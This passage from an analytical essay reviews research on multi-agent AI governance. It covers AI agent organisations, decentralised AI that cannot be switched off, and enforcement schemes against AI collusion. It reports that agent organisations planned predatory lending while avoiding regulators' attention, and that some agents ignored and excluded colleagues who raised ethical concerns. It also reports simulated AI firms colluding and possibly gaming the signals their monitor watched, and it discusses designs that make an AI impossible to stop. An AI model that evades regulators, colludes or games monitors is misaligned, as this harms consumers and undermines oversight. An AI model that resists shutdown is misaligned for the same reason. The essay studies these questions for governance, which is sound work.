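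The shared agent had no interests of its own, whereas a real one would belong to a company that might favour its best customers. The experiment therefore measures what people lose when their agents fail to coordinate, but not what they would lose if a shared agent were selfish. The remedies suggest that people could avoid much of the loss from poor coordination without handing everything to one agent. However, the researchers could impose those remedies on every agent in the experiment, and nobody can do that to AI systems in general.

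### Well-behaved agents in badly behaved organisations

Even agents that share a goal can produce results that each would have rejected alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents running on the same model. In ten tasks, the agents had to give business advice in situations resembling cases where American regulators had punished companies. The other two tasks were the news recommender and the sepsis program that Srinivasan and colleagues later used to study diffusion of responsibility.

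In one task reported by Shen and colleagues, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed financial education instead. The multi-agent organisation proposed finding customers in poor neighbourhoods and offering them loans that refinanced automatically, and it planned how to attract less attention from regulators. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 and 0.35.

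Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting costs, tended not to consider the ethics of the whole plan. When other agents raised concerns, these agents ignored their emails and later stopped including them. Single agents refused more often than organisations of agents, but this explained only about 22% of the difference in ethics between the two. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also judged the organisations' proposals less ethical, giving them 0.38 on average, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents.

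With a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the business tasks and almost vanished on the sepsis task, but it stayed the same for the news recommender. GPT models mostly showed no gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. So organisations of AI agents don't inevitably behave worse than their members, but testing each member alone can't show that the group is safe. The same limit applies to a balance among many AI systems, since it also depends on how they interact.

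### Systems that nobody can switch off

If a group of AI systems goes wrong, people need to be able to correct or stop it. Philip Rosedale wants nobody to be able to edit or stop his Angels, which would protect them from a tyrant but also prevent anyone from fixing a mistake in their design. Tang's kami are supposed to accept shutdown, and Civic AI describes a steward that treats its shutdown as a success because its community no longer needs it. That makes a kami easier to correct, but also easier for a hostile government to remove.

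*Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, a position paper for the AI conference NeurIPS, argues that training models split across many independently owned computers would reduce the risks from frontier AI, partly by allowing new forms of governance. This is plausible if the main danger is a company misusing its model, since no single owner could control the model, but less plausible if the danger comes from the model itself.

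Owners could in principle stop such a model by withdrawing their machines. Suppose a network splits a model into 100 parts and keeps each part on ten different machines. The model fails once all ten copies of any part are gone. If each owner has a 50% chance of switching off, the model has a 9% chance of failing, which rises to 94% if each owner's chance is 70%. So most owners would have to act, and some might be earning money from the network. A network designed to survive dropouts would also make new copies of any part that was about to disappear.

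Ben Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, worries instead that somebody could copy part of a decentralised AI and replace its good goals with harmful ones. He and his colleagues at SingularityNET are building such a system. He proposes splitting the component that chooses each step of the AI's reasoning into encrypted pieces held by different computers. The computers would compute each step together without any of them having access to the whole component, so none would hold a complete file for a thief to steal. Riskier tasks would need approval from a larger and more varied group of computers.

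Goertzel acknowledges several weaknesses. A thief could collect enough of the network's answers to train an imitation, or create enough fake members to form a group that could give consent. A properly authorised group could also use the AI for something harmful. The network would be easiest to copy early on, before it had built up much protected knowledge. His plan includes audits and human review, but an auditor would also find it harder to examine a component that never exists in one readable piece. The consent requirement is promising because it would let members refuse a dangerous task without shutting down the whole network.

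### Who enforces the common rules?

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes extending constitutional checks and balances to AI. It would treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and divide authority among several levels, as a federal country does. It argues that AI now makes decisions and shapes choices on a scale that laws for products or platforms don't cover, but it doesn't claim that AI is conscious or should have legal personhood. The proposal assumes a liberal democracy with working courts.

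Most AI systems act for the company or government that runs them, so treating AI as a separate actor could count the owner's power twice in the balance, once as an enterprise and once as an AI. It could also let the owner blame the AI for decisions that the owner had trained or instructed it to make.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose more specific machinery. A public document would list what agents must not do and what happens if they do it. One program would watch for violations, and another would impose warnings, fines or suspensions and let agents earn their way back. Agents wouldn't need good values, because breaking the rules wouldn't pay. The condition for this is:

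p · S ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from breaking the rule, p is the chance that the violation triggers a penalty and S is the expected loss from that penalty. If cheating earns an extra $100 a round and leads to a penalty a quarter of the time, the penalty must cost at least $400.

A companion experiment by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), also titled *Institutional AI*, tested this in a simulated market. Two AI firms repeatedly chose how much to produce of each of two goods. They couldn't talk to each other, but they could collude by each taking over one good and leaving the other to their rival. The researchers ran 90 simulations under each set of rules:

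| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A written ban in the firms' instructions | 44.4% |
| Monitoring with fines and suspensions | 5.6% |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced average collusion for all six combinations of models. The fines took between 35% and 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and 81 of the 90 runs included at least one warning or penalty.

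The result supports Tang and plex's view that cheating needs consequences. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion largely by the same signs that triggered the penalties. These were how much each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated the market for each good. The simulated firms may have learned to avoid those signs without competing as hard as they could, and plex expects public measures to be gamed in this way. The researchers acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds. Real firms would also have more ways to cheat. The simulation deducted fines automatically, but real firms could challenge them in court or move abroad.

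To punish a very large company or AI system, an enforcer would need the power to take its money, cut its computing power or shut it down. Anyone who captured the enforcer would gain that power over everybody. Pierucci and colleagues accept that their approach moves the alignment problem from the agents to the people who design the institution. Civic AI also leaves open who decides what counts as local and who may refer a problem to a higher level.

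Several bodies could share the power to punish. Suppose there are five, and each has an independent 10% chance of being captured by someone who wants to abuse that power. If any one of them can suspend an AI system, there is a 41% chance that at least one captured body could do so unjustly. If all five must agree, the chance of an unjust suspension falls to one in 100,000, but there is a 41% chance that a captured body could block a justified one. If three of the five must agree, the chance of each is about 0.9%. But if one government appoints all five, or they all rely on the same AI model for advice, they are no longer independent and the risk could be far higher.

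The enforcer would also have to keep depending on people. If it funded itself with fines on AI companies and used AI for inspections, it would depend on citizens as little as a government funded by oil does. An elected parliament could keep some control by making the enforcer's budget and powers expire every year unless parliament voted to renew them. For this to work, someone else would have to control the enforcer's bank account and computers so that it couldn't keep operating after losing the vote.
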